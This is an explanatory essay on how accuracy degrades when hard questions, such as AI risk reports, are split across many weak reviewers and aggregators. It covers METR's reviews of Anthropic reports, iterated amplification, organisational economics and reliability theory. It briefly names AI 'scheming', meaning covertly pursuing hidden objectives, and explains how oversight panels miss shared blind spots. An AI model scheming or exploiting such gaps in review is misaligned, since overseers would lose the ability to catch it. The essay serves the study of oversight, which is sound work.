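# How errors compound when hard questions are split across many weak reviewers

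## What splitting a question across weak reviewers means

Some questions are too large or too hard for any one person to answer, or even to check. A common approach is decomposition, in which someone splits the question into subquestions, different people or AI models answer them separately, and someone combines the answers. Large organisations work this way, and several proposals for supervising advanced AI systems depend on it. The combined answer can still be wrong even if everyone involved does a decent job.

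In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic issued a long report on the risks of its models. It concluded, among other things, that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Whether the report supports that conclusion is an example of a hard question.

Anthropic had already divided its risk report by threat model, or route to catastrophe, with five pages on automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers those five pages. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, identified five claims as central to the argument. For each one, its reviewers asked whether the reasoning held, whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly, and whether METR agreed. They agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research in the fields that matter,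 though they found significant issues in the reasoning, and they were uncertain whether this was enough to call the risk low. After combining their judgments on the separate claims, they agreed with the report's conclusion but found its evidence inadequate to establish it. Their agreement relied on outside evidence, namely METR's own tests of the model and months of public use without a credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous science.

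### The parts of a split question

METR's reviewers were specialists, and one small team handled all five claims. Splitting a question is harder with weak reviewers, who are people or AI models that can judge a small piece with some error rate but cannot judge the whole question. The error rate is the probability that a reviewer misjudges a piece.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which runs to 186 pages, is a convenient example of a document to split across reviewers. Its section on misalignment (roughly, models acting on aims their developers did not intend) rests on eight numbered claims, two of which have four subclaims each. The six undivided claims and eight subclaims make fourteen pieces, so fourteen strangers could review one each. An aggregator then has to combine four verdicts on subclaims into a verdict on Claim 3, and eight verdicts on claims into a final answer. The aggregator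 may be a person, a model or a fixed rule such as "accept only if every piece passes", and it can make mistakes too.

The depth of such a tree is its number of levels, here three (the final answer, claims and subclaims). Its span is the number of people or agents reporting to one node, here eight at the top and four lower down. A wider span makes the tree shallower but gives each aggregator more answers to weigh. With 10,000 pieces, a span of ten needs four layers of aggregators, while a span of 100 needs only two.

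An external check is a test that does not depend on any reviewer's opinion, such as running a program or having a computer verify a proof. Some of the report's evidence could be checked this way; for instance, a reviewer with access could rerun an evaluation of the company's monitoring software. But no program can check the claim that severe, undiscovered misalignment is very unlikely.

Splitting up the work of producing an answer differs from splitting up the work of checking one. A producer has to decide how to divide the question. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a network, divided into three pieces: attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two kinds of attack might interact. Without the third piece, two good answers could still leave the network poorly defended. A checker usually works from a division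 already made by whoever wrote the answer. This saves labour, but a reviewer who works down the writer's list of claims won't check anything the writer left out. One of METR's main objections to the February report concerned such an omission. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not *fully* automate AI research, and METR pointed out that a model could speed up research dramatically while people still set its direction. Fourteen strangers checking numbered claims might well have missed that, because none of the claims covered it.

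### Three ways to lose accuracy

Wrong judgements on pieces, lost context and failures of coordination can each reduce accuracy. A survey of 16 Anthropic staff, used as evidence in the February report, shows all three. Anthropic relied mainly on this survey because Opus 4.6 had outgrown most of the company's automated tests of autonomy. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

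The simplest loss is a wrong judgement, where the reviewer has everything needed to answer correctly but still gets the answer wrong. METR suspected that the survey's respondents had made this kind of error, because its own randomised trials of AI's effect on software developers' productivity had left it sceptical that people can estimate how much AI changes their work.

Lost context is information that a reviewer needed and never received, or that a summary dropped. Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, but five of the 16 had at first given answers other than "unlikely". Anthropic went back to those five, and one of them never directly answered the question. As METR (2026) put it, the company had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR learnt this from correspondence; a reviewer who saw only Anthropic's statement could have reasoned perfectly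 and still been misled. The questionnaire also lost context because its lowest option was a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the risk at 1% ticked the same box as one who put it at 49%.

Reviewers of different pieces may also have very different amounts of context. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the August report for METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. The second review agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both reviews state their level of access near the top,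 but an aggregator who received only the two verdicts would not know how much information each was based on.

Failures of coordination arise between the pieces. The person dividing the question may cut it in the wrong place, two reviewers may do the same piece, nobody may do a piece that matters, or a reviewer may misunderstand the brief. Anthropic attributed the five stray survey answers partly to a misunderstood brief, saying that some respondents had been forecasting an easier or different threshold. The February review also shows how a piece can go unreviewed. Anthropic treated AI research as an "early proxy" for other dangerous fields because it expected automation to show up in AI research first. METR thought this was likely to be correct but did not investigate it deeply, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. It also did not review the report's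 two sections on chemical and biological weapons, which might have settled part of the matter. METR disclosed both gaps.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Having more reviewers vote on the same piece can cancel out individual mistakes, but it doesn't help if they all read the same faulty summary or if no one was given the piece that mattered. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make a related distinction between errors in individual pieces of research and errors in combining them. They argue that an overall safety assessment can be badly wrong even when every piece of research behind it is correct.

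### A hundred steps at 99%

Suppose an answer depends on 100 steps, every step must be right, and each is right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that the whole answer is right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

If 100 reviewers each err independently one time in a hundred, and any single mistake makes the final answer wrong, the answer is correct a little over a third of the time. The expected number of mistakes is one. More generally, the probability that *n* steps with a small error rate *p* all succeed is about *e*^(−*np*), so it depends on the number of steps times the error rate.

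| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Splitting the checking of a finished argument across many reviewers can stop nearly all bad arguments while also rejecting most sound ones. Using the same numbers, suppose 100 reviewers each check one step, each is wrong 1% of the time, and one objection is enough to reject the argument. They reject a sound argument about 63% of the time because at least one of them raises a false alarm. An argument with exactly one bad step gets through less than once in 200 tries.

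The 37% figure rests on assumptions that often fail in real cases. The first is that every step must be right for the conclusion to be right, which isn't true of many questions. For example, METR was uncertain about one link in Anthropic's argument but still accepted the conclusion because it had other grounds for it.

Independence is a strong assumption, because the error rate alone does little to determine how often the whole answer is right. Suppose an answer takes 100 steps, all of which must be correct, and 1% of steps go wrong. If the mistakes fall together, so that every step fails in one attempt out of a hundred, the answer is right 99% of the time. If they are spread evenly, with exactly one mistake in each attempt, the answer is never right.

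Errors that cluster do less harm than independent errors in a chain of steps, but more harm when someone relies on several pieces of evidence to back each other up. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each with evidence that a new AI model is not "scheming", which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If the papers are treated as ten independent findings, scheming looks improbable. But if all ten rest on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they are much closer to one finding, and the true risk is much higher than the assessment suggests.

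The arithmetic also leaves out error correction. If a second look corrects nine mistakes in ten without adding new ones, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 37% to 90%. But the second look has to be even-handed. Anthropic followed up only with staff whose answers implied more risk, so any answers that changed were likely to imply less risk. METR rated this a minor issue and had no reason to think the company had pressed anyone hard.

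### Where the question arose in AI

AI researchers took up the problem in earnest around 2018 under the name factored cognition, the hypothesis that hard thinking can be done through many small contributions from people or models who do not see the whole. *Factored Cognition*, from the non-profit Ought, introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, each with 15 minutes of their own. Suppose each copy also has 100 assistants. These two rounds of delegation involve 10,101 workers and about 2,500 hours of thought, but no worker spends more than 15 minutes. At an error rate of 1%, about 100 of them would return something wrong.

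HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealised version, with no limit on the rounds. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described it in 2016. A person answers questions with the help of a machine that answers exactly as that person would if they had the machine. In effect, the person consults a copy of themselves, who can consult another copy, and so on. Nobody can build HCH, but Christiano offered it as a precise description of what a person's judgement would be after a great deal of reflection.

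Iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, is an attempt to get something like this from a trainable system. A person splits a question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly, and the improved model answers the subquestions in the next round. The model's first answers are random, so the person is effectively working alone. The model then learns to answer easy questions, which lets the person answer slightly harder ones, which the model learns in turn. Nobody has to run the enormous tree. The method can also handle a document too long for the person to read, such as a hundred-page design, if the person can divide the question while looking at only small parts of the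 text.

OpenAI stated that this rests on two assumptions, that a person can see what smaller parts a task is made of and that they can do the very smallest parts unaided. The 2018 experiments tested neither. They used five toy problems, and a hand-written algorithm stood in for the person. In one problem, the model had to work out where an item ends up after a shuffle is repeated up to 63 times. The algorithm split a question about 32 repetitions into two questions about 16, with the second starting from the position where the first ended. Across the five problems, the model learned almost as fast with this method as with ordinary training on correct answers. The method needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to divide a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked answers. Christiano and colleagues found that errors compounded mildly, with accuracy dropping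 slightly at each extra level of depth because one correct answer required several correct answers at the level below.

People may not be able to divide messy real questions this cleanly. Bowkis and colleagues object that existing schemes assume a person can judge each subquestion clearly and correctly, when experts will still disagree on some of them. They still think decomposition is useful as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true in AI safety research.

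Christiano and colleagues were optimistic partly because human organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting incentives. They argued that copies of one model would be easier to coordinate, because each is trained only to solve the problem it is given, and that the collaboration does not have to be efficient as long as it helps at all. The argument is reasonable as far as incentives go, but copies of one model also share training data and blind spots, so they are more likely than a mixed group of employees to make the same mistake.

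Economists had already studied a similar problem in firms. Nobody at the top of a large company can take in everything its employees know, so the people below have to summarise, make decisions and pass information up. How often each person errs and how much each report leaves out then determine how many levels the company should have and who should be able to approve or stop a project.

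## Theory: how individual mistakes add up or cancel

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) examined how the arrangement of fallible reviewers affects which projects get approved. Earlier economic models had treated firms as if they never misjudged a project. In the paper's simplest model, every proposal is either good or bad. A reviewer accepts a good one with probability *p* and a bad one with probability *q*, where *p* is larger than *q*, so the reviewer has some ability to tell them apart. Reviewers judge independently and pass on their verdicts but not their reasons.

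### Approval in series and in parallel

Each reviewer is assumed to accept a good proposal with probability *p* and a bad one with probability *q*, independently of the others. Under serial approval all *n* reviewers must accept, so a good proposal passes with probability *p*^*n* and a bad one with probability *q*^*n*. Under parallel approval a proposal fails only if all *n* reviewers reject it, so the probabilities of passing are 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* and 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. A majority of three accepts a good proposal with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. For a bad one, *q* replaces *p*.

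Suppose each reviewer accepts 80% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones. The last column below shows the net gain from 100 proposals, half of them good, if each accepted good proposal earns 1 and each accepted bad one loses 1.

| Arrangement | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% | 25 |
| Two in series | 64% | 9% | 27.5 |
| Three in series | 51.2% | 2.7% | 24.3 |
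| Two in parallel | 96% | 51% | 22.5 |
| Three in parallel | 99.2% | 65.7% | 16.8 |
| Majority of three | 89.6% | 21.6% | 34 |

Serial approval stops more bad proposals but also rejects more good ones, while parallel approval accepts more of both. Adding reviewers to either does not reliably help. Here a second reviewer in series helps, but a third leaves the organisation worse off than it was with one. Only the majority vote beats a single reviewer on both good and bad proposals.

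Sah and Stiglitz, in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), give a test for choosing between series and parallel. If two reviewers read every proposal, the arrangement affects the outcome only when they disagree. Serial approval then rejects the proposal, and parallel approval accepts it. Parallel approval is therefore better if the proposals that split the reviewers are worth accepting on average. In the example, 32% of good proposals and 42% of bad ones split the reviewers. If good and bad proposals are equally common and have equal stakes, serial approval is better. Parallel approval becomes better once the total gain from accepting all the good proposals is more than about 1.3 times the total loss from accepting all the bad ones.

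When gains and losses balance, the test is whether *p* + *q* is below 1. If it is, the reviewers are strict and mostly err by rejecting good proposals, so it helps to give rejected proposals a second chance. If the sum is above 1, the reviewers are lenient, and it is better to make accepted proposals pass a second review.

Unequal stakes can outweigh these effects. If one bad approval costs ten times what a good one earns, every arrangement in the table loses money except three reviewers in series. A series of four does best, even though it rejects almost 60% of the good proposals.

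Mixed structures often do better than pure ones. Ten reviewers in series accept only 11% of good proposals. If the ten are split into two lines of five and either line can approve a proposal, they accept 55% of the good proposals and still only 0.5% of the bad. Sah and Stiglitz loosely compare this arrangement to a market economy, where an inventor rejected by one company's managers can try another company.

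### Committees and the cost of reviewing

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies committees of *n* members that accept a proposal if at least *k* approve. The best *k* follows from treating each vote as evidence. With the numbers above, an approval multiplies the odds that the proposal is good by *p*/*q*, or about 2.7, and a rejection multiplies them by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), or about 0.29. Two approvals and one rejection therefore double the odds, three approvals multiply them by 19, and one approval and two rejections cut them to about a fifth.

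The committee should accept when this multiplier exceeds the total loss at stake in bad proposals divided by the total gain at stake in good ones. If that ratio is 1, the committee should require two approvals out of three. At 10 it should require all three, and at 0.1 one is enough. Above 19, even unanimous approval from three such reviewers is not enough evidence to accept a proposal.

A committee should therefore require more approvals when the set of proposals is worse. A larger committee should also require more approvals, but fewer than one extra per added member. If reviewers are as likely to reject a good proposal as to accept a bad one, the required number rises by one for every two members added, and the best rule moves closer to a simple majority as the committee grows.

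Reviewing also takes time and money, which are central concerns of the 1988 paper. A committee of ten reads every proposal ten times. Ten reviewers in series, with the same *p* and *q*, read a good proposal 4.5 times on average and a bad one only 1.4 times, because most bad proposals are rejected at the first or second reading. Ten reviewers in parallel read a good proposal 1.25 times on average and a bad one 3.2 times. When reviewing is expensive, it is therefore better to use reviewers one at a time. Some AI systems similarly collect votes until one answer leads by a set margin. When a decision is urgent, a committee is better because its members can all read at once.

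Pure serial or parallel approval is seldom the best available structure, according to *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* (2001). Sah and Stiglitz had earlier suggested that simple structures are so common anyway because a complex one tuned to one mix of proposals might do badly when the mix changes.

Researchers have since tested the model on real organisations, but it leaves out some things that matter there. Sah and Stiglitz themselves noted that people will bring different proposals to a strict organisation than to a lenient one. Reviewers may also change their behaviour when they know that others will check the same work. The 1988 paper addresses one version of this problem by showing that if reviewers accept at least half of good proposals and at most half of bad ones, a committee member who wants the best outcome should vote on the evidence, whatever the others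 do. But the proof takes the quality of that evidence as given, so it does not cover a reviewer who reads less carefully because colleagues are reading too.

### When more votes make the answer worse

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic result on majority voting in 1785. His jury theorem assumes that voters choose independently between two answers and that each has the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the panel grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time on a panel of three, 75% on a panel of 11, and 98% on a panel of 101.

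The theorem also implies that larger panels do worse when each voter is wrong more often than right. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the same three panels are right 35%, 25% and 2% of the time.

Adding two voters to an odd-sized panel shows why. They can change the result only if the panel was split by a single vote. If the right answer was one vote ahead, both newcomers must be wrong to overturn it. If it was one vote behind, both must be right to rescue it. Write *c* for each voter's chance of being right. For a panel of 2*m* + 1, the chance of a rescue minus the chance of an upset is

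C × [*c*(1 − *c*)]^(*m*+1) × (2*c* − 1)

where C is the number of ways to choose *m* voters from 2*m* + 1. Everything in this expression is positive except possibly the last factor, which is negative when *c* is below one half. Each added pair then makes the panel worse.

A reviewer's overall accuracy may hide this danger, because someone who is right about 80% of documents may still miss most flaws of a subtle kind. Suppose reviewers accept 95% of sound arguments but also 60% of arguments with a certain subtle flaw. A majority of 101 such reviewers will accept about 98% of the flawed arguments.

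These reviewers are still useful because they approve sound arguments more often than flawed ones, but a majority rule is the wrong way to combine their votes. Requiring 80 approvals out of 100 would pass nearly every sound argument and stop nearly every flawed one. Sah and Stiglitz point out that with any threshold between *q* and *p*, decisions approach perfection as the committee grows. Choosing such a threshold requires knowing roughly where *p* and *q* lie, and there may be no way to find that out for a kind of flaw that nobody has catalogued.

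### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

Engineers faced the same problem in early computers, whose parts often failed. Moore and Shannon (1956), in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, studied relays, which are switches that should close when powered and stay open otherwise. They proved that enough poor relays, suitably arranged, can form a circuit as reliable as desired. Current passes through two relays in series only if both close, and through two in parallel if either closes. The same mathematics applies to reviewers.

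For example, a reviewer who accepts 80% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones can be replaced with two pairs of reviewers, who accept a proposal if both members of at least one pair approve it. Together, these four reviewers accept 87% of good proposals and 17% of bad ones. Replacing each of the four in the same way gives 16 reviewers, who accept 94% of good proposals and 6% of bad ones. Another round gives 64 reviewers, who accept 98.7% of good proposals and 0.7% of bad ones.

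Sah and Stiglitz objected that the nested arrangement itself explains little of the result, because perfection requires an unlimited number of components, and with unlimited components many simpler structures are perfect too. Even with only 16 reviewers, a flat committee that requires nine approvals accepts 99.3% of good proposals and 2.6% of bad ones, which is better on both counts than the nested arrangement of the same size. Since every reviewer costs something, an organisation should stop well short of perfection. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, added that even free reviewers might not achieve perfection, because people also garble what they tell each other.

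So far, the votes have been counted without error. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, pointed out that in a machine made of unreliable parts, the part that takes the majority vote is also unreliable. Repeating the vote requires another vote on the results, which Shannon compared to the old question of who will watch the watchman.

The chain of 100 steps from earlier comes out right 37% of the time if each step has a 1% error rate. If three independent reviewers do each step and a perfect majority vote decides the result, the figure rises to 97%. But if the person counting the votes also errs 1% of the time, it drops to 36%, because counting adds about as many errors as voting removed.

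The mathematician John von Neumann found two ways around this in his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics*. One of the basic parts he uses is a "majority organ", which takes three yes-or-no inputs and outputs the answer that at least two of them share. His first method builds each part of a machine from three unreliable copies and devices to compare them, and repeats this throughout. Shannon explains that this method holds the error at a fixed level but cannot push it as low as one likes, and that the number of components grows exponentially with the size of the original machine.

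The second method carries each yes or no on a bundle of many lines at every step, and the answer counts as yes if nearly all the lines carry a yes. A single failure then spoils only one line out of thousands. Von Neumann estimated that majority organs with an error rate of 1 in 200 could form a unit with an error rate of 10^−20, using 60,000 components for every one in the original design. This is possible in principle, but few organisations could assign 60,000 people to each decision.

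### When the aggregator errs

A tree of majority votes shows how much error an aggregator can introduce before voting stops working. The reviewers at the bottom all judge the same yes-or-no question. Each aggregator takes the majority of three answers, but mistakenly reports the opposite with probability *e*.

Suppose each of the three answers is wrong with probability *x*, independently. The true majority is wrong if exactly two are wrong, with probability 3*x*²(1 − *x*), or if all three are, with probability *x*³. These add up to 3*x*² − 2*x*³. The report is wrong if the majority is wrong and the aggregator reports it faithfully, or if the majority is right and the aggregator slips:

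*x*′ = (1 − *e*)(3*x*² − 2*x*³) + *e*(1 − 3*x*² + 2*x*³) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)(3*x*² − 2*x*³)

The same formula applies at the next level, with *x*′ in place of *x*. If the reviewers at the first level are wrong 20% of the time, the error rate at the top is as follows.

| Levels of voting | Reviewers | Perfect aggregators | *e* = 5% | *e* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 3 | 10.4% | 14.4% | 26.2% |
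| 2 | 9 | 3.0% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| 3 | 27 | 0.3% | 7.5% | 33.1% |
| 5 | 243 | practically 0 | 6.1% | 37.2% |
| 10 | 59,049 | practically 0 | 5.9% | 43.0% |

If each aggregator makes a mistake 5% of the time, the overall error rate settles near 6%, however deep the tree is. If each makes a mistake 20% of the time, every level makes the answer less reliable, and a deep enough tree is no better than a coin flip.

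The dividing line is *e* = 1/6. To see this, measure how far an answer is from a coin flip by *d* = 1 − 2*x*, which is 1 for an answer that is always right and 0 for a guess. The formula becomes

*d*′ = (1 − 2*e*)(3*d* − *d*³)/2

When *d* is small, the *d*³ term hardly matters and each level multiplies *d* by about 1.5(1 − 2*e*). If *e* is below 1/6, this factor is above 1, so a small *d* grows from level to level until the *d*³ term stops the growth at *d*² = 3 − 2/(1 − 2*e*). For *e* = 0.05, this gives *d* = 0.88, or an error rate of 5.9%. If *e* is 1/6 or more, *d* shrinks at every level.

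Von Neumann knew that majority votes fail once the parts' failure rate reaches 1/6. Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, proved that no other way of combining three inputs does better. They also proved that below 1/6, a tree of such parts can compute any yes-or-no function of its inputs with an error rate that stays below one half. This matters for decomposition, where the nodes have to combine answers to different questions, not just recount votes on one. The tree needs extra levels that only correct errors. At a failure rate of one in a thousand, it is enough for these to make up about 31% of the levels, and some functions need at least 0.2%. The proof for rates up to 1/6 assumes that every part fails at exactly the known rate. If designers know only an upper limit on the rate, the proven range stops at about 8.4%.

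An aggregator that combines more inputs can err more often and still allow reliable computation. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) gives the limit on the aggregator's error rate for every odd number of inputs. This limit rises from 17% with three inputs to 23% with five, 30% with nine and 44% with 101. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) puts the limit for two inputs at about 8.9%.

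This is an argument for wide, shallow trees. If 27 reviewers report directly to one aggregator with a 5% error rate, the final error rate is about 5.0%, compared with 7.5% when the same 27 report through three levels. But the comparison holds only if the aggregator errs no more often with 27 answers than with three. That is reasonable when the aggregator only counts votes, but doubtful when it must read long written opinions and decide what they amount to. An aggregator error rate of one in six is also plausible in that kind of work.

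### Correlated errors

All of these results assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. But people with the same training tend to miss the same things, and researchers have measured similar overlaps in the mistakes of different AI models.

The standard correction treats the votes as numbers, 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and looks at how much their average varies. For *n* independent votes the variance of the average is *v*/*n*, where *v* is the variance of one vote. If every pair of votes has correlation *r*, it is (*v*/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Setting this equal to the variance for a smaller number of independent votes gives the effective number of votes:

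*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With a correlation of *r* = 0.2, 100 reviewers are equivalent to 4.8 independent ones, and 1,000 are equivalent to 4.98. However many reviewers are added, the equivalent number cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is 5. Even a correlation of 0.05 reduces 100 reviewers to the equivalent of about 17.

A shared blind spot is the simplest way for this to happen. Suppose that every reviewer gets the same one question in 21 wrong, and that on the other 20 each reviewer errs independently 16% of the time. Each reviewer is then wrong 20% of the time, and the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is exactly 0.2. A panel of 101 gets nearly all of the other 20 questions right but still misses the shared one, so its error rate is 4.8%, and adding more reviewers of the same kind can't lower it. Five independent reviewers with the same 20% error rate would reach 5.8% by majority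 vote, so the formula's estimate of about five effective votes is close here.

It isn't always so close, because the correlation alone does not determine how accurate a majority vote will be. Consider reviewers who never err on five questions in nine and err 45% of the time on the other four. They too are wrong 20% of the time overall, and their correlation is higher, at 0.31. Yet on every question each reviewer is more likely to be right than wrong, so by Condorcet's theorem a large enough panel will get nearly everything right. The lower limit on a majority's error rate is the share of questions on which most reviewers go wrong. Two groups can have the same correlation and very different limits, so a study that reports only the correlation does not show what the limit is.

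Correlation weakens serial approval as well. In the earlier example, two independent reviewers in series accept 9% of bad proposals. They accept 19.5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 30%, the same as one reviewer, if they always agree. Adding one reviewer with different blind spots can then help more than adding dozens of the same kind, even if the new one is somewhat less accurate.

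### A long line or a flat panel

Engineers who design sensor networks study how best to arrange the sensors, a problem called decentralised detection. Many sensors each pick up independent, noisy evidence on the same yes-or-no question, and each can send only a short message. In a flat panel, they all report to one centre. In a line, each sensor combines its own evidence with the previous sensor's message and passes on a new one. Unlike in serial approval, an early "no" can still become a "yes" later in the line.

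Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, found the limit for a line in which every member follows the same rule and the message can take *m* values. When yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and each member's own evidence is right 80% of the time, their formula simplifies to a lowest possible error rate of

1 / (1 + 4^(*m*−1))

If reviewers are each right 80% of the time and can pass on only a yes or a no, an endless line of them does no better than one reviewer alone, who is wrong 20% of the time. When a reviewer's own evidence conflicts with the message from earlier reviewers, the two are equally reliable, so the reviewer has no reason to prefer either. The reviewer can then repeat the message, which adds no information, or ignore it, which discards the earlier reviewers' work.

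The limit falls sharply when each reviewer can report a few more than two values. A third value, such as "unsure", lowers it to 5.9%, a fourth lowers it to 1.5%, and with eight values it is about 1 in 16,000. Reporting confidence can therefore preserve much of the information that a bare verdict would lose.

A flat panel has no such limit, even with yes-or-no messages. With *n* of the same reviewers, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most 0.8^*n*, or about two in ten billion for 100 reviewers. Each added reviewer cuts this bound by 20%, so the error falls exponentially.

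Lines do better if members can follow different rules depending on their position. Three message values are then enough for the error to approach zero, but Tay, Tsitsiklis and Win proved that it falls more slowly than exponentially. In *Data Fusion Trees for Detection* (2008), they showed that the error does fall exponentially for trees with a fixed number of levels. The rate is often as good as a flat panel's, which Tay and Tsitsiklis call surprising in *Error Exponents for Decentralized Detection in Tree Networks*.

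An organisation too large for everyone to report to one person can therefore add a few levels without necessarily losing much accuracy, as long as it then grows by adding people to those levels rather than adding more levels. The theorems assume very large numbers of reviewers who have independent evidence and use the best possible rules, so we can infer little from them about a team of twenty. They also account only for the number of values a message can take, not the time needed to write and read it.

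## Theory: what communication costs in a hierarchy

Writing and reading reports takes up much of the working time in a large organisation. In *Bounded Rationality, Indeterminacy, and the Theory of the Firm*, Radner (1996) estimated that more than a third of employees in US firms, and perhaps half, process information or support those who do. Economists have modelled the burden this work places on an organisation whose members all want the same thing and are short only of time and attention. Nobody in these models shirks or lies, and in most of them nobody makes a mistake. Other models cover the further losses caused by conflicting interests.

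### The time it takes to combine answers

Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treats managers as processors of limited capacity. He judges an organisation by how many managers it needs and how long it takes to turn information into a decision. Suppose the job is to add up a list of numbers. Each manager takes one unit of time to read a number, or a colleague's subtotal, and add it to a running total. Sending a subtotal takes no time.

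One person needs 16 units of time to add 16 numbers, while eight people need five. Each of the eight first adds two numbers, which takes two units. Four of them then each read a neighbour's subtotal, two of those four read another, and one of the last two reads the last subtotal.

Hiring more people would not make this any faster. In one unit a person can merge at most two subtotals into one, so the number of subtotals can at best halve. Including the first unit, which everyone spends reading a first number, the minimum time for *N* numbers is

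1 + log₂ *N*

Doubling the list adds one unit of time, so 1,024 numbers take at least 11 units and a million take about 21. Radner calls this the "iron law of delay". The law applies to any operation in which the grouping doesn't matter, such as finding the largest number in a list.

If reading one verdict takes an hour, 5,000 people could combine the verdicts on 10,000 pieces in 15 hours, while one person would need 10,000 hours. This works only if each summary of combined verdicts is as quick to read as a single verdict, and if the pieces can be combined in any order. Counting approvals meets the second condition, but judging how attacks on a network's servers and routers might interact does not, because someone has to look at both together.

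In Radner's model, managers always add correctly. *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I* (Schulte and Grüner, 2003) introduces mistakes. In its model, an organisation must find the best of *N* options by comparing two at a time, and a manager may discard the better one in any comparison. The table applies this model to 16 options and an error rate of 10% per comparison.

| Arrangement | People | Time | Chance of picking the best |
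|---|---|---|---|
| One person reads everything | 1 | 16 | 46% |
| Four people report to a fifth | 5 | 8 | 63% |
| Regular tree, two reports per manager | 15 | 8 | 66% |
| Radner's fastest tree | 8 | 5 | 66% |

Every arrangement makes 15 comparisons in total, but the number the best option has to win varies. In either tree it has to win four. With one reader, it may have to win all 15 if it comes up early. Schulte and Grüner proved that the fastest tree is also more accurate than a regular tree or a flat panel of about the same size.

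For a divided question, this means errors build up along the path from a piece to the final answer, and a good tree keeps that path short. Even so, the best of 1,024 options must win ten comparisons to be chosen, which happens only 35% of the time. The person at the top sees only one finalist and can't tell whether a better option was eliminated lower down. Schulte and Grüner also assume that a close comparison is no harder than an obvious one, which probably makes the model overestimate how often large blunders occur and underestimate how often subtle ones do.

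Delegation is less attractive when the facts keep changing. In *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1996), new data arrive in every period, and a manager who reads a subordinate's report has less time for current data. The paper gives a case in which one manager working alone makes the best decisions even if extra managers cost nothing. Van Zandt and Radner compare this to reading today's newspaper instead of hearing a summary of the past five days' news. Reviewers face a similar choice when developers update a computer system every week, because a summary that takes a month to assemble describes a version that is several updates old.

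### When specialising is worth the extra reading

People read familiar material faster. *The Firm as a Communication Network* (Bolton and Dewatripont, 1994) weighs this gain against the time it takes to absorb what colleagues send. Suppose 40 documents, half on computer security and half on biology, take a generalist an hour each. If a specialist needs half an hour, two specialists can read them all in 20 hours of combined work instead of 40, but one of them must then read the other's report. Specialising saves labour only if reading the report takes less than 20 hours. If the report is just the other specialist's 20 documents with annotations, reading it takes an hour per document and the saving disappears.

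The 1992 working-paper version of *The Firm as a Communication Network* describes organisational design as a decision about who may communicate with whom. In its model, efficient networks are centralised, and managers delegate only when they are overloaded. Centralisation is plausibly efficient because it reduces the number of reports people have to read. If 100 reviewers all read each other's reports, they do 9,900 readings in total, but if each report goes to one reader on its way to the top, they need only 99.

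Their hierarchy looks more conventional than Radner's because they consider a steady flow of work. Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, compare the two using batches of four items. Two people can finish a batch in three units of time if each reads two items and one then reads the other's result. With three people, two read the items and the third reads only their reports. This takes four units per batch and more labour, but nobody is busy for more than two units, so a new batch can start every two units instead of every three. A review team with one urgent question should therefore have its senior people read raw material as well as reports, while a team with a constant queue may do better with some people who only combine reports.

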